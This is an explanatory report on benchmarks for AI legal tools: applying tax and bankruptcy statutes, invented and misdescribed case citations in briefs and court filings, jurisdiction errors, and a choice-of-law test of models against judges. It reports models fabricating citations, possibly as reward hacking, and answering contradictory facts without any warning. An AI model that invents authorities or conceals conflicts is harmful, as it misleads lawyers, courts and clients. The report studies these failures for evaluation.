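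The advantage is less consistent when models have to code the rules themselves. *Reasoners or Translators?* reproduces results from Jurayj and colleagues on SARA's tax amounts. When the models wrote their own programs, OpenAI's o3 rose from 56% correct to 75%, but GPT-5 fell from 76% to 53%. GPT-5's wrong answers also fell, from 24% to 13%, because it gave no answer when its program failed a check. A tax adviser might prefer GPT-5's result with programs, since a person would handle the unanswered questions before anything went to the client.

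Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in *DeonticBench*, a collection of 6,232 problems on taxes, airline baggage fees, immigration and housing. On 35 especially hard SARA amounts, GPT-5.1 got 16% right when it answered directly and 44% when it wrote a program from the statute, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 41% to 22% when it wrote a program. The margins of error are around 15 points, but the two differences are in opposite directions and large enough to show that no one method suits every model.

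Current models can be very good at this work. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, gave models the forms and instructions for 2025 US tax returns. The 2025 rules include a real change of the kind in Noor's statute. They cap the deduction for state and local taxes at $40,000, and the cap shrinks for people with incomes above $500,000. Certified accountants wrote the test returns and answers independently of the researchers' programs, so an error in a program could not carry over into the answer key.

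When GPT-6 filled in the returns directly, 38% were correct in every line that the test checked, or 66% when it could search the web. When it turned the forms into a program before filling in the returns, 95% were correct, and this rose to 100% after it used a separate set of returns to find and fix its mistakes. Claude Fable 5.1 got 40% right directly and 55% with its first program, and its best result after repairs was 92.5%.

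The two methods may not have been tested on the same returns. The paper describes 51, but the direct scores are all multiples of 2%, as they would be for 50 returns, and the program scores are all multiples of 2.5%, as they would be for 40. The result for GPT-6 still holds, because even if its first program had failed on ten missing returns, it would have got 38 of 50 right, twice as many as the direct method.

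A firm that translates a statute into code can also have a lawyer check the code and then reuse it for every client. This only works for rules that can be coded. A program can apply a dollar limit, but it can't decide whether a tool is "reasonably necessary" for someone's trade.

### How newer models apply a statute directly

The best results on clean, short cases are high. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) gave six models the statute and 91 SARA tax cases. GPT-5 mini came within 10% of the right amount in 96.7% of cases, and three other models did so in 89% to 93%. These four models came within 1% in 81% to 90% of cases.

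The other two models did far worse. GPT-5.2 came within 10% in 29.7% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 17.9%. Both had to return a single number and, in their default settings, did not reason first. In the SARA+ study, GPT-5.2 ran at a medium reasoning setting and got the exact amount in 73% of the original cases. The cases and instructions differed somewhat, but the reasoning setting probably explains much of the gap.

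The tolerance also matters, because the original SARA rule allowed an error of up to 10% or $5,000, whichever was larger. Under that rule, a model that ignored the amendment and answered $2,800 for Noor would have been marked correct.

Longer problems are harder for models. *OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026) generates new bankruptcy problems on demand. The model receives the relevant statutes and has to work out which property a bankrupt person can keep. It must use the person's past addresses to choose the right state's rules, match each item to an exemption and divide the dollar limits among the items. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the model gave every correct item and nothing else. The best models scored above 0.9 on basic problems, but none of the thirteen models scored above 0.63 on any advanced task.

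The system can change one feature at a time, which shows where models fail. GPT-5's score on the hardest task fell by only 0.03 points when the number of possessions rose from two to eight. Adding past addresses lowered scores more. Reasoning models were nearly perfect with one address, but their scores fell by at least 0.145 points when the number rose from three to four. Irrelevant facts, such as a boat course in another state, had little effect on the strongest models on simple tasks but lowered their scores on the hardest one. A client's file usually contains many such facts. The models tested date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

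The facts a client gives can also contradict one another, and a lawyer would then ask the client which was true. Sadowski and Chudziak inserted a contradiction into SARA cases, for example by stating that Alice and Bob filed jointly in a case that also had them filing separately. The models could decline to answer, but the four accurate models did so in at most 15% of cases. They gave the answer to the original case 63% to 76% of the time, with no warning.

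The same models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions when the researchers asked them to check the facts instead of calculating the tax. Adding this check and withholding the answer whenever it found a conflict reduced accuracy on clean cases by at most about five points. A buyer could reasonably ask whether a product includes such a step, since it requires only one extra call to the model. The check performs worst on conflicts that depend on a legal test. For instance, a person can have a child but no dependents, because not every child counts as a dependent.

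All these tests supply the law. In practice a model often has to remember or find it, which is a separate skill from applying it. In *CLAW* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), ten models had to identify the article number of provisions in Chinese statutes, and the best was right 58.8% of the time. *NitiBench+* (2026), a Thai benchmark, separates the two skills by testing models from memory, with a search tool, and with the sections the court had used. Most models did better with search, but even when given the right sections they still fell short in reasoning from the statute to the case. *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) reports that letting models look up parts of a long statute as they work can improve the best results on hard problems, but often makes weaker models worse at calculations.

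### What a fair test needs

A fair test compares a model's performance on a familiar statute with its performance on a changed one, and keeps everything else the same. Both versions should have cases of the same length, with the same number of steps and the same share of true statements, and their false statements should be equally far from the truth. Some people should also take both versions, to show whether the changed one is harder.

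The changes should affect both the arithmetic and which rule applies, as lowering Noor's limit does. The answer under the old rule makes a good false statement for the changed version. A model that accepts "$2,800" after the amendment has probably used the old law, while one that accepts "$3,870" may only have miscalculated.

Someone such as a tax lawyer or accountant has to work out the answer key from the text of the statute, rather than relying only on the program under test. A second expert should recheck any question that nearly every model gets wrong. If the test compares two methods, both should receive the same materials.

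With about 200 questions in each version, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%, if the two versions are treated as separate samples. The tester should report the model, its settings, and how far an amount can be off and still count as correct, and should count wrong answers separately from refusals to answer. Some cases should have missing or contradictory facts, so that refusing is the right response.

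Finally, the changes should be new each time, because SARA+ is already public. A vendor that wants to show its product can apply a new statute could let the court or regulator choose the change. The court's expert could alter a threshold on the morning of the test, work out the answers by hand and see whether the product's answers change with the law.

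## Measuring invented and misdescribed authorities

A model taking the MBE answers each question with a letter and cites no cases, so even answering all 200 correctly would not show how often it invents cases. SARA has the same limit because the tester supplies the statute. An essay exam comes closer to measuring this, but candidates write from memory and can usually pass by stating the right rule without citing a source.

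A brief needs a source for each disputed point of law. A model that has learned what citations look like can produce a citation with plausible parties, a volume number, a court and a year, whether or not the case exists. To measure how often this happens, a tester has to ask the model for authorities and look up every one.

### Four errors and how to find them

Imagine that in 1998 a court decided *Smith v. Jones*, holding that a tenant may withhold rent after giving the landlord written notice. A brief could go wrong in these ways:

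| Error | What the brief does | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented authority | Cites *Smith v. Johnson*, which does not exist | Look up the citation and compare the name, court and year |
| False quotation | Puts words in quotation marks that are not in *Smith v. Jones* | Search the decision for the exact words |
| Misdescribed authority | Cites *Smith v. Jones* as holding that no notice is necessary | Read the decision |
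| Overruled law | Describes *Smith v. Jones* correctly, but a higher court overruled it in 2015 | Use a citator, a database of how later courts have treated each case |

Looking up a citation takes seconds. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a free lookup on CourtListener, a public database of court opinions run by the non-profit Free Law Project. She warns that the lookup shows only that a case exists. Commercial citators require a paid subscription. A misdescribed holding takes the most skill to find, because the reader must distinguish what the court decided from what a party argued or a dissenting judge wrote.

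Some citations pair the wrong case name with a volume and page where a real case appears. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The case at that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* Someone who checked only that the citation led to a case would miss the error.

The opposite mistake is to treat a citation as invented because a search did not find it. Liu and colleagues' tests of AI citation checkers included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup could not find. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5 flagged 25%. A litigant with only free databases could make the same mistake about a citation in an opponent's brief.

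The same tests show how far a judge or lawyer can rely on an AI checker. The researchers planted errors in excerpts from appellate briefs filed before 2022, and added case summaries written by older models. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of its flags were correct. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.8, found only 62.8% of the errors, but 76.1% of its flags were correct. GPT-5 caught 83.2% of the misdescribed holdings but only 52.8% of the wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers. Either system could help a law clerk decide what to read first, but the clerk would still need to do the reading even if the system flagged nothing.

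### Early tests of chatbots and legal research tools

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), the first large measurement, tested four general chatbots, working from memory, on randomly chosen US federal cases. The fourteen kinds of question included whether a case existed, who wrote the majority opinion, what year it was overruled, and a request for a quotation from it. Hallucination rates ranged from 58% of answers for ChatGPT 4 to 88% for Llama 2. The models often accepted false premises in the questions and were poor at judging when they were wrong.

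The researchers had no answer key for some of the harder questions, so they looked for contradictions among a model's answers. Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of the models' statements of a case's main holding against Westlaw, a commercial legal database. They could confirm only 42, and the models were wrong about most of the 300.

The 58% figure still doesn't measure the share of invented citations in a brief. A random federal case is usually obscure, and the models did better on prominent cases, which lawyers cite more. When someone asks for support on a point of law, the model can also cite cases on which it is more accurate. The models in the study are also long obsolete.

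Vendors responded to the problem with retrieval-based tools. LexisNexis, for example, promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Varun Magesh and colleagues tested such promises in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). They wrote more than 200 legal queries and preregistered the study, recording their plan before seeing the results. They put the queries to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products (Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI) and GPT-4, and checked the answers by hand.

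An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. The three legal tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, less often than GPT-4. Westlaw's tool hallucinated nearly twice as often as either of the other two.

These figures include many errors besides invented cases. When someone asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, it named a real case with a real citation. But Wilgarten is fictional, and another judge wrote the opinion. The link would work, so this false answer could still literally meet the vendor's promise about linked citations.

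A tool can also have a lower hallucination rate because it answers fewer questions. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the queries accurately. Ask Practical Law AI had a similar hallucination rate, but more than 60% of its answers were incomplete because it declined to answer or gave no proper source. If Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of all queries, at least two in five of its complete answers were hallucinations, compared with about one in five for Lexis+ AI. A buyer should therefore ask for the hallucination rate among answered questions as well as among all questions.

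The first version of the study covered Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's research tool. Thomson Reuters objected that this was the wrong product for general legal research. The researchers then added the Westlaw tool, which did worse than Ask Practical Law AI.

Another objection is that the researchers chose queries to expose weaknesses, so the rates may be higher than a lawyer would see in a normal week. That is a good reason not to quote 17% or 33% as the error rate for ordinary work. It does not justify the advertising, because a vendor's promise to avoid hallucinations covers hard questions too. The products have also changed since 2024, so the figures do not measure how Lexis or Westlaw perform now.

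### Lawyers and AI tools on the same questions

Lawyers make research mistakes too, so a fair judgement of a tool needs a human comparison. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (October 2025) provides one. Law firms including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss supplied 200 US research questions with reference answers, and Vals AI dropped one because it contained an error. In July 2025 the testers put the questions to ChatGPT with web search and to three legal research products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers at a US firm answered the same questions and could use any tool except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians marked each answer without knowing who or what had written it.

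Accuracy made up 50% of the overall score, the quality of the cited sources 40% and presentation 10%. The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. On 150 questions, the AI products' average was higher than the lawyers' score, by a mean of 31 points. Where the lawyers did better, they led by a mean of 9 points. The lawyers had fewer scores of zero. Vals AI suggests that the lawyers' shorter answers lost marks for leaving out parts of the reference answer.

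The three legal products averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, but scored six points higher on the quality of their sources. A buyer who saw only the accuracy scores would have concluded that paying for a legal database made no difference.

Even a separate score for sources does not measure how often a product cites something false. Under the marking guide, an answer gets one point out of three for sources if it cites some of the right authorities along with erroneous ones that don't support the answer. If it is otherwise perfect, it earns 50 points for accuracy, 13 for sources and 10 for presentation, or 73% in total. That is higher than the lawyers' average, but a lawyer who filed the answer unchecked could get into trouble with the court.

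The study cannot update the figures for Lexis and Westlaw, because neither took part. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and some did. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer. Blind marking protects against favouritism in the scores, but it doesn't stop vendors from keeping weak products out of the study.

### Are newer models better?

Liu and colleagues tracked free ChatGPT over two years by giving eight successive default models the same 92 requests for legal documents, similar to filings that had gone wrong in court. They looked up more than 8,000 case citations in CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases.

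The rate fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for early versions of GPT-4o in mid-2024. It then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. The rise is too large to be due to chance. Newer models tend to cite less famous cases, but this cannot fully explain the rise, since the GPT-4o models cited the most obscure cases and had the lowest rates.

The study is good evidence that a newer model is not automatically safer, but weaker evidence about the models people use now, since GPT-5.1 is a year old. It is also unclear from the main text whether the models could search the web, which could greatly affect the results. The count leaves out misdescribed authorities, so the true error rate per citation was higher for every model.

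*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) suggests how much that omission can matter. The benchmark examined 5,140 citations of numbered legal provisions by fifteen models. Of the cited provisions, 1.6% did not exist and 45.2% existed but did not support the statement they were cited for, so a check for existence alone would have missed almost all of the errors. The best model, GPT-5.4, was right in 90.3% of its citations and the worst in 23.1%. An automatic grader classified the citations, and a three-person legal team agreed with its warnings about wrong or invented citations in 91% of the answers they checked.

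The numbering of statutes partly explains the imbalance. If a code has 2,000 articles, any wrong number between 1 and 2,000 still matches a real article, whereas a wrong volume and page for a case may not match any case. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026), which tested models on Saudi and European data protection law, found that 40% of the wrong citations on answerable Saudi questions were within three articles of the right one. The models' stated confidence averaged 0.91 out of 1 for fabricated citations and 0.95 for correct answers, so it was little help in finding the errors.

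The task and the wording of the request also affect the rate. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested whether models could recover case citations without search. On the tasks that depended most on recall, 20 of the 21 models gave misleading answers more than 94% of the time. That is a good reason not to rely on a model's memory for case citations, but few lawyers with a search tool would do so.

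*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) found that the fabrication rate in legal answers was 17.87% with neutral instructions and jumped when the prompt signalled that citations were expected, partly because the models cited more. The study did not count unverifiable citations as fabricated, and these made up 9.37% of the legal citations. Anyone who quotes a low rate should therefore be able to say how the testers counted citations they could not find.

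### What search changes

A model with search can open a case before citing it. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models released between February and June 2026. The models could search the web and CourtListener, read whole opinions and work for up to three hours. Fifteen practising US lawyers wrote and reviewed the 413 research questions, spending about four hours on each.

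An answer passed only if it met every requirement on the lawyers' list and its sources were verified. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed on 42.9% of the questions, and the weakest on 12.6%. With partial credit, the scores ranged from 68% to 86%. Most failed answers were therefore partly right but lacked something the lawyers required, such as a controlling case or the correct conclusion.

In a further 4.3% of runs, the answer met every legal requirement but failed the source check, because a link was dead or led to something other than the authority named. On average about 27% of answers passed, so roughly one in seven answers that met every legal requirement had a bad source. The paper does not separate dead links from invented cases, which are more serious. It also does not give a rate of bad sources among answers that failed for other reasons.

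Without search, Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate fell to 8.7%. The source check may explain part of the fall, since a model working from memory would have to remember web addresses, but Opus's partial-credit score also fell, from 85.4% to 63.0%. Models that searched more were not necessarily more reliable. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 29 tool calls per question, while Kimi K2.6 averaged 112 and had a pass rate of only 15.5%.

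Later models do better. On the live leaderboard for Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 55.77%, while Muse Spark 1.3 Max, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each scored 55.29%. The test set has 208 questions, so these scores match 116 and 115 correct answers, a difference of one question. The 42.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 covers all 413 questions, so comparing it with the newer scores is approximate, but the gain of about 13 points is probably real.

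In the Thai tests of *NitiBench+*, six of the 33 models did worse with a search tool than without one. A brief can also go wrong when all its cases are real and every citation could pass a lookup. Hicks describes research by Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes wrote briefs that relied on decisions a court had set aside, or that conceded points the client did not need to give up.

A vendor's report should therefore count each type of error separately. Thomson Reuters (2026), describing its own benchmark, distinguishes between fabricated authorities, statements attributed to the wrong source, and claims with no citation. It accepts that "a single accuracy score cannot show" these differences. A buyer can require the same breakdown from any vendor and ask who checked the citations and against which database.

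### From a rate per citation to the risk in a brief

If the probability that a citation is invented is p, and a brief has n citations, the probability of at least one invented citation is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% and 30 citations, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%, if errors are independent. The table gives the chance for other rates and numbers of citations. The last row uses the rate that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1.

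| Invented citations | Brief with 10 citations | 30 citations | 60 citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 45% |
| 6.57% | 49% | 87% | 98% |

The formula assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one invented citation doesn't make another more likely. Real errors probably cluster, because search may have been switched off for the whole brief, or the brief may cover a subject on which the model can produce few real cases.

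Clustering lowers the share of briefs affected. Suppose 100 briefs have 30 citations each, and 30 of the 3,000 citations are invented. The number of affected briefs can be anywhere from one, if a single brief contains all 30, to 30, if no brief contains more than one. So at an average rate of 1%, between 1% and 30% of briefs are affected. The 26% expected if errors are independent is near the top of that range.

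Invented citations tend to cluster, so anyone who finds one has reason to check all the others. Masnick (2026) reports a US case in which lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation were caught citing fake cases and then filed a corrected brief that cited more fake cases.

If a lawyer catches nine out of ten invented citations before filing, the rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance that a brief with 30 citations contains at least one invented citation falls from 26% to 3%. But a lawyer who only confirms that each case exists will not catch misdescribed authorities.

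### Invented cases in court

Courts have been dealing with these errors since 2023. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. According to Hicks, appeals courts now quote the judge's remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" to other lawyers.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in cases where generative AI produced false material. It had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people without lawyers, but Hicks counts more than 800 that involve licensed lawyers.

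In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee knew of two or three cases in February 2025, and his collection had grown to 100 entries by late October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). He provisionally classifies 64% of the entries as involving people representing themselves and 18% as involving lawyers and law-firm teams. The entries include confirmed, suspected and disputed cases, and he warns that inclusion does not establish that anyone used AI.

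In one of the most recent British examples, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most criminal cases in England and Wales, decided to continue prosecuting a child, and his lawyers challenged the decision in the High Court. The written record of the decision referred three times to a 2024 case called *R v J*. Both sides agreed that no such case existed (Rose, 2026, *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*).

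The prosecutor then said that she had meant *R v JTB*, a real decision from 2009. The child's lawyers replied that the principles she had attributed to *R v J* were not in *R v JTB* either. If they were right, the corrected citation named a real case but misdescribed it. The judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but found that the error did not affect the outcome, because the principles in the record were not wrong in law.

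The court did not say where the citation came from. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) says The Guardian understands it came from an AI answer in an internet search, so the prosecutor may never have opened a chatbot. In July the CPS had admitted putting AI-invented cases before the High Court in an extradition appeal. The errors were noticed before the hearing.

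*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) notes that judges' own rulings have also contained such errors. In 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew error-filled rulings. They later explained in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley that an intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT and a law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Errors can also enter a ruling through a proposed order, which a party's lawyer drafts for the judge to sign. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) mentions proposed orders with fictitious or misattributed authority.

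### Why these counts give no error rate

We can't calculate an error rate from Charlotin's database because nobody knows how many court filings people drafted with AI over the period it covers. His 2,334 cases would be 2.3% of 100,000 filings, but only 0.02% of ten million. Charlotin told Robert that he does not think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

The numerator is uncertain too. A case enters a database only if someone notices the error, a court mentions it in a decision and the compiler finds that decision. An opponent with a Westlaw subscription is more likely to notice than one without a lawyer. Many lower courts do not publish most of their decisions, and Charlotin's coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. A court may also allow a correction without mentioning the error in a decision. Misdescribed holdings are probably the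 most undercounted, because they are harder to spot and lawyers also misread cases without using AI.

The trend is hard to interpret for the same reasons. Liu and colleagues, writing in June 2026, describe steady growth in affected filings, but their chart shows a cumulative total, which can never fall. Robert reports 462 new cases in Charlotin's database in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. Lawyers may also have become more careful, or judges may no longer find fake citations worth writing about. The latest figures may also rise as more decisions are found.

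The databases are even less informative about particular products. Courts often do not establish which tool someone used, let alone the version or whether search was on. Even if most of the identified cases involved ChatGPT, that might only reflect its popularity. Similarly, Lee's 64% does not show that people without lawyers make more errors per filing, because nobody knows how many filings each group produced with AI.

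A court system could estimate how many of its filings cite invented cases by checking every citation in a random sample. If eight of 400 briefs contained an invented case, the rate would be 2%, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points. The court should also check a sample from before 2022, since people made citation errors before they had chatbots. The AI checkers that Liu and colleagues tested found more than ten mistyped citations in the original human-written briefs.

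## Checking performance in the jurisdiction and on current law

A brief can rely on another state's law, or on a rule the legislature has since changed, even if every case it cites is real and accurately described. The MBE rarely reveals such mistakes because it tests general principles rather than the law of any one jurisdiction.

A model can get the place or date of the law wrong in four ways:

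- It applies the law of the wrong country or state. For example, a tenant in Sydney asks when the landlord must return the deposit, and the model answers "21 days", which is California's rule.
- It mistakes the level of a court. A brief asks a judge to follow a trial court's decision, although the state's highest court has held the opposite.
- It applies superseded law. An employee asks how much notice an employer must give, and the model answers "two weeks", although an amendment raised the period to four weeks in January.
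- It misses a conflict between laws. Two Nebraska residents have a car accident in Kansas, and the model applies Kansas law without noticing that a court might apply Nebraska's.

### The same problems in three cities

In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) gave three models 100 everyday legal problems, setting each one in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. The problems came from a legal advice forum on Reddit, with 25 each on housing, employment, family, and crime or traffic. The researchers rewrote each post as one or two neutral sentences and a question, and removed words that suggested a particular place, such as "DMV". A test based on each city's own statutes might instead have compared easy law in one city with hard law in another.

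The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which powered popular chatbots in late 2024. Each model had to answer each question, cite a provision that supported the answer, and summarise that provision. The researchers asked every question ten times and marked only the most frequent response. Two of the researchers, both lawyers who had worked in practice, looked up the cited provisions and compared them with the summaries.

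A summary was "accurate" if it was right in all essential respects, and a "minor hallucination" if it was right in most. One model correctly said that a California landlord has 21 days to return a deposit but cited subsection (g)(1) instead of (h)(1), and this error counted as minor. Anything worse was a "major hallucination". For example, one answer about Sydney cited a section as letting a court issue a warrant for a defendant who fails to appear, but the section is about offenders who challenge the loss of their parole or a similar order. Responses saying that no written law applied had a separate label.

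Both lawyers marked 201 of the responses that cited a law. Their agreement was 0.66 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. Researchers usually call that substantial, but the lawyers still disagreed often enough that a gap of a few points between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

The table shows the share of responses with any hallucination, with major hallucinations in brackets:

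| Model | Los Angeles | London | Sydney | "No law" responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% (13%) | 58% (40%) | 55% (38%) | 10 of 300 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48% (34%) | 49% (36%) | 63% (54%) | 75 of 300 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% (25%) | 57% (36%) | 65% (46%) | 1 of 300 |
| All three | 45% (24%) | 55% (37%) | 61% (46%) | 86 of 900 |

The overall differences between cities are too large to be due to chance. For individual models, the evidence is clearest for major hallucinations, which varied significantly by city in all three.

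Only 0.5% of responses cited a law that did not exist. In nearly all the errors, the response cited a nonexistent section of a real law or misstated what a section says.

Sydney's results varied greatly by subject. The models cited the New South Wales tenancy act 32 times, and every one of those answers was wrong in some respect. They cited Australia's national employment act 33 times and were wrong in 39% of those answers. On housing problems, the hallucination rate was 79% in Sydney and 55% in Los Angeles, but on employment problems it was 41% in Sydney and 43% in Los Angeles. Sydney's overall rate would therefore mislead an employment lawyer there.

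Curran and colleagues suggest that models know more about laws that apply to more people, because more people write about them. California has about 39 million residents and New South Wales about 8 million. The researchers did not test this explanation, and others are possible. For instance, housing was the hardest subject on average. California also groups much of its law into a few large codes, which may make that law easier to cite. The models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles, compared with 78 for London.

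The lawyers marked the summary of the provision, not the answer to the client's question, so the rates do not measure how often the models gave wrong advice. The tenant in Los Angeles would have received the right deadline despite the minor hallucination. Conversely, a model could accurately summarise a provision that does not decide the case. The researchers checked that each answer addressed the question and that the summary supported it, and confirmed this in all but 22 of 900 responses, but they did not mark the answers as right or wrong.

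The rates also make Gemini look more reliable than they should, because a "no law" response counted as free of hallucination. Gemini gave that response to a quarter of the questions, and the study does not report checking whether it was correct. When the models did cite a law, Gemini hallucinated in 71% of responses, compared with 54% for GPT-4o and 56% for Claude.

### Whether a repeated answer is more reliable

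Curran and colleagues also asked each question ten times to test whether variation in a model's answers could warn of hallucinations. The more often a model repeated an answer word for word, the less likely that answer was to contain a hallucination. The correlation was −0.89 for all hallucinations and −0.94 for major ones, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship.

These correlations compare hallucination rates for groups of answers, sorted by how often the model repeated them. Repetition is a weaker guide to whether a single answer is right. The correlation was also weaker for GPT-4o, at about −0.6. A product giving different answers to the same question is a good reason to look up the law. A consistent answer still needs checking, because a model that has learned an outdated rule may repeat it every time.

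### Newer models and other legal systems

The three models are now obsolete, and no one appears to have repeated the three-city test with models from 2026, so 61% can't be taken as the current error rate for Sydney. The closest recent evidence comes from Colombia, where *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* tested fifteen models without internet access on 1,042 questions in ten areas of law.

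Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 answered 85.9%. On the 737 questions that required a written answer, no model averaged above 0.451 out of 1 for correctness. An automatic grader compared each answer with an expert's, and an answer could lose marks for leaving out a detail or adding one, so an average below 0.5 does not mean that a model was wrong more than half the time.

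A second automatic grader accepted only 8.8% of a sample of the written answers, while human experts considered 41.8% of them useful to a practising lawyer. The experts' figure covers all fifteen models, including weak ones, so the best models probably did better. Even so, the multiple-choice scores greatly overstated the quality of the written work. But they were a good guide to which models were better, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between the two formats.

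Consulting several models would not have solved the problem. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, 87% of them on average chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of all fifteen scored 84.3%, below the best single model.

Reliability can also depend on the type of source. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, the models hallucinated 66.9% of their references to precedents and 14.8% of their references to statutes. A low error rate on statutes is therefore poor evidence that a tool cites case law accurately. This matters most in common-law countries such as England and the United States. In the same study, the hallucination rate for all references was highest in criminal procedure, at 41.4%.

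The best model in one country may not be the best in another. When Xu and colleagues tested models from early 2025 on identifying article numbers in Chinese law, the four from Chinese developers took the top four places, and OpenAI's models were well behind. On case analysis, however, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, and Doubao 1.5 Pro, which had been best at identifying articles, came seventh. Gemini was one of the two automatic graders, but the other, DeepSeek-R1, produced the same ranking.

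Results can differ within a country too. Dahl and colleagues found that models' knowledge of US federal case law varied between the regional circuits. A vendor that has tested its product only on California law has little evidence of how the product performs on the law of the other 49 states.

### Choosing between two states' laws

When a problem involves two places, someone has to decide which place's law governs before applying it. Lawyers call this choice of law. In Vals AI's 2025 comparison, both the lawyers and the AI products did worse on questions that span several jurisdictions.

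Klerman and Spamann (2022, *Law Matters*) gave 61 US federal judges 50 minutes to solve a choice-of-law problem. Posner and Saran (2026, *Silicon Formalism*) gave the same materials to language models.

In the problem, a passenger is badly injured in a car her friend is driving. Her damages for pain, scarring and similar harm come to $750,000. Kansas limits such damages to $250,000, and Nebraska has no limit. The two friends live in one of these states, and the accident happens in the other.

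Some judges decided the case as a Wyoming court, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. The others decided it as a South Dakota court, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The researchers took that to be the friends' home state. They also varied which state was the accident site and which was the home state, and whether the passenger or the driver was more sympathetic, making eight versions of the case.

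The judges chose the expected law 52% of the time. GPT-5 received each version 25 times and chose it in all 200 runs. Other models' results were:

| Model | Chose the expected law |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-4.1 always applied the law of the friends' home state, so it was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case. Its overall score looks like the result of guessing, but a South Dakota lawyer who tested it only on local cases like this one would have found no errors.

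The 52% figure may understate the judges' performance. South Dakota's test considers several connections, including where the injury happened and where the parties live, and Posner and Saran doubt that choosing the law of the accident state was always an error. Wyoming's rule leaves much less room for argument. If the four Wyoming versions of the case are weighted equally, the judges followed the rule about 77% of the time. GPT-5 still did better, but by a smaller margin.

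Some judges may have avoided Kansas law because they thought its limit was unjust. Only 31% applied the limit, although the expected answer required it in 46% of their cases. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 showed a significant tendency to favour the more sympathetic party.

According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner remains sceptical that AI will replace judges, partly because good judging may require more than following rules strictly. But a lawyer who asks a research tool which state's law applies usually wants the rule applied consistently, and the newest models did that better than the judges on this problem.

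The experiment was easier than legal practice in that the models did not have to notice the conflict or find the law. They received both sides' arguments, the full text of the authorities cited, and an instruction to choose between Kansas and Nebraska law. The 200 runs also covered only eight versions of a single case, so GPT-5's perfect score is little evidence of how it would handle, for example, a contract dispute involving three countries.

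### Law that has changed

The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's limit on damages in 2019, after the judges had taken part in the experiment. Posner and Saran kept the original materials, and each time they asked whether Kansas limits such damages, the model's answer was yes. That was correct for the experiment, but a lawyer with a real case today would need a warning that the limit was gone. A retrieval-based tool with an outdated database could lead a model to present the old limit as current law, even if its reasoning from the statute was faultless.

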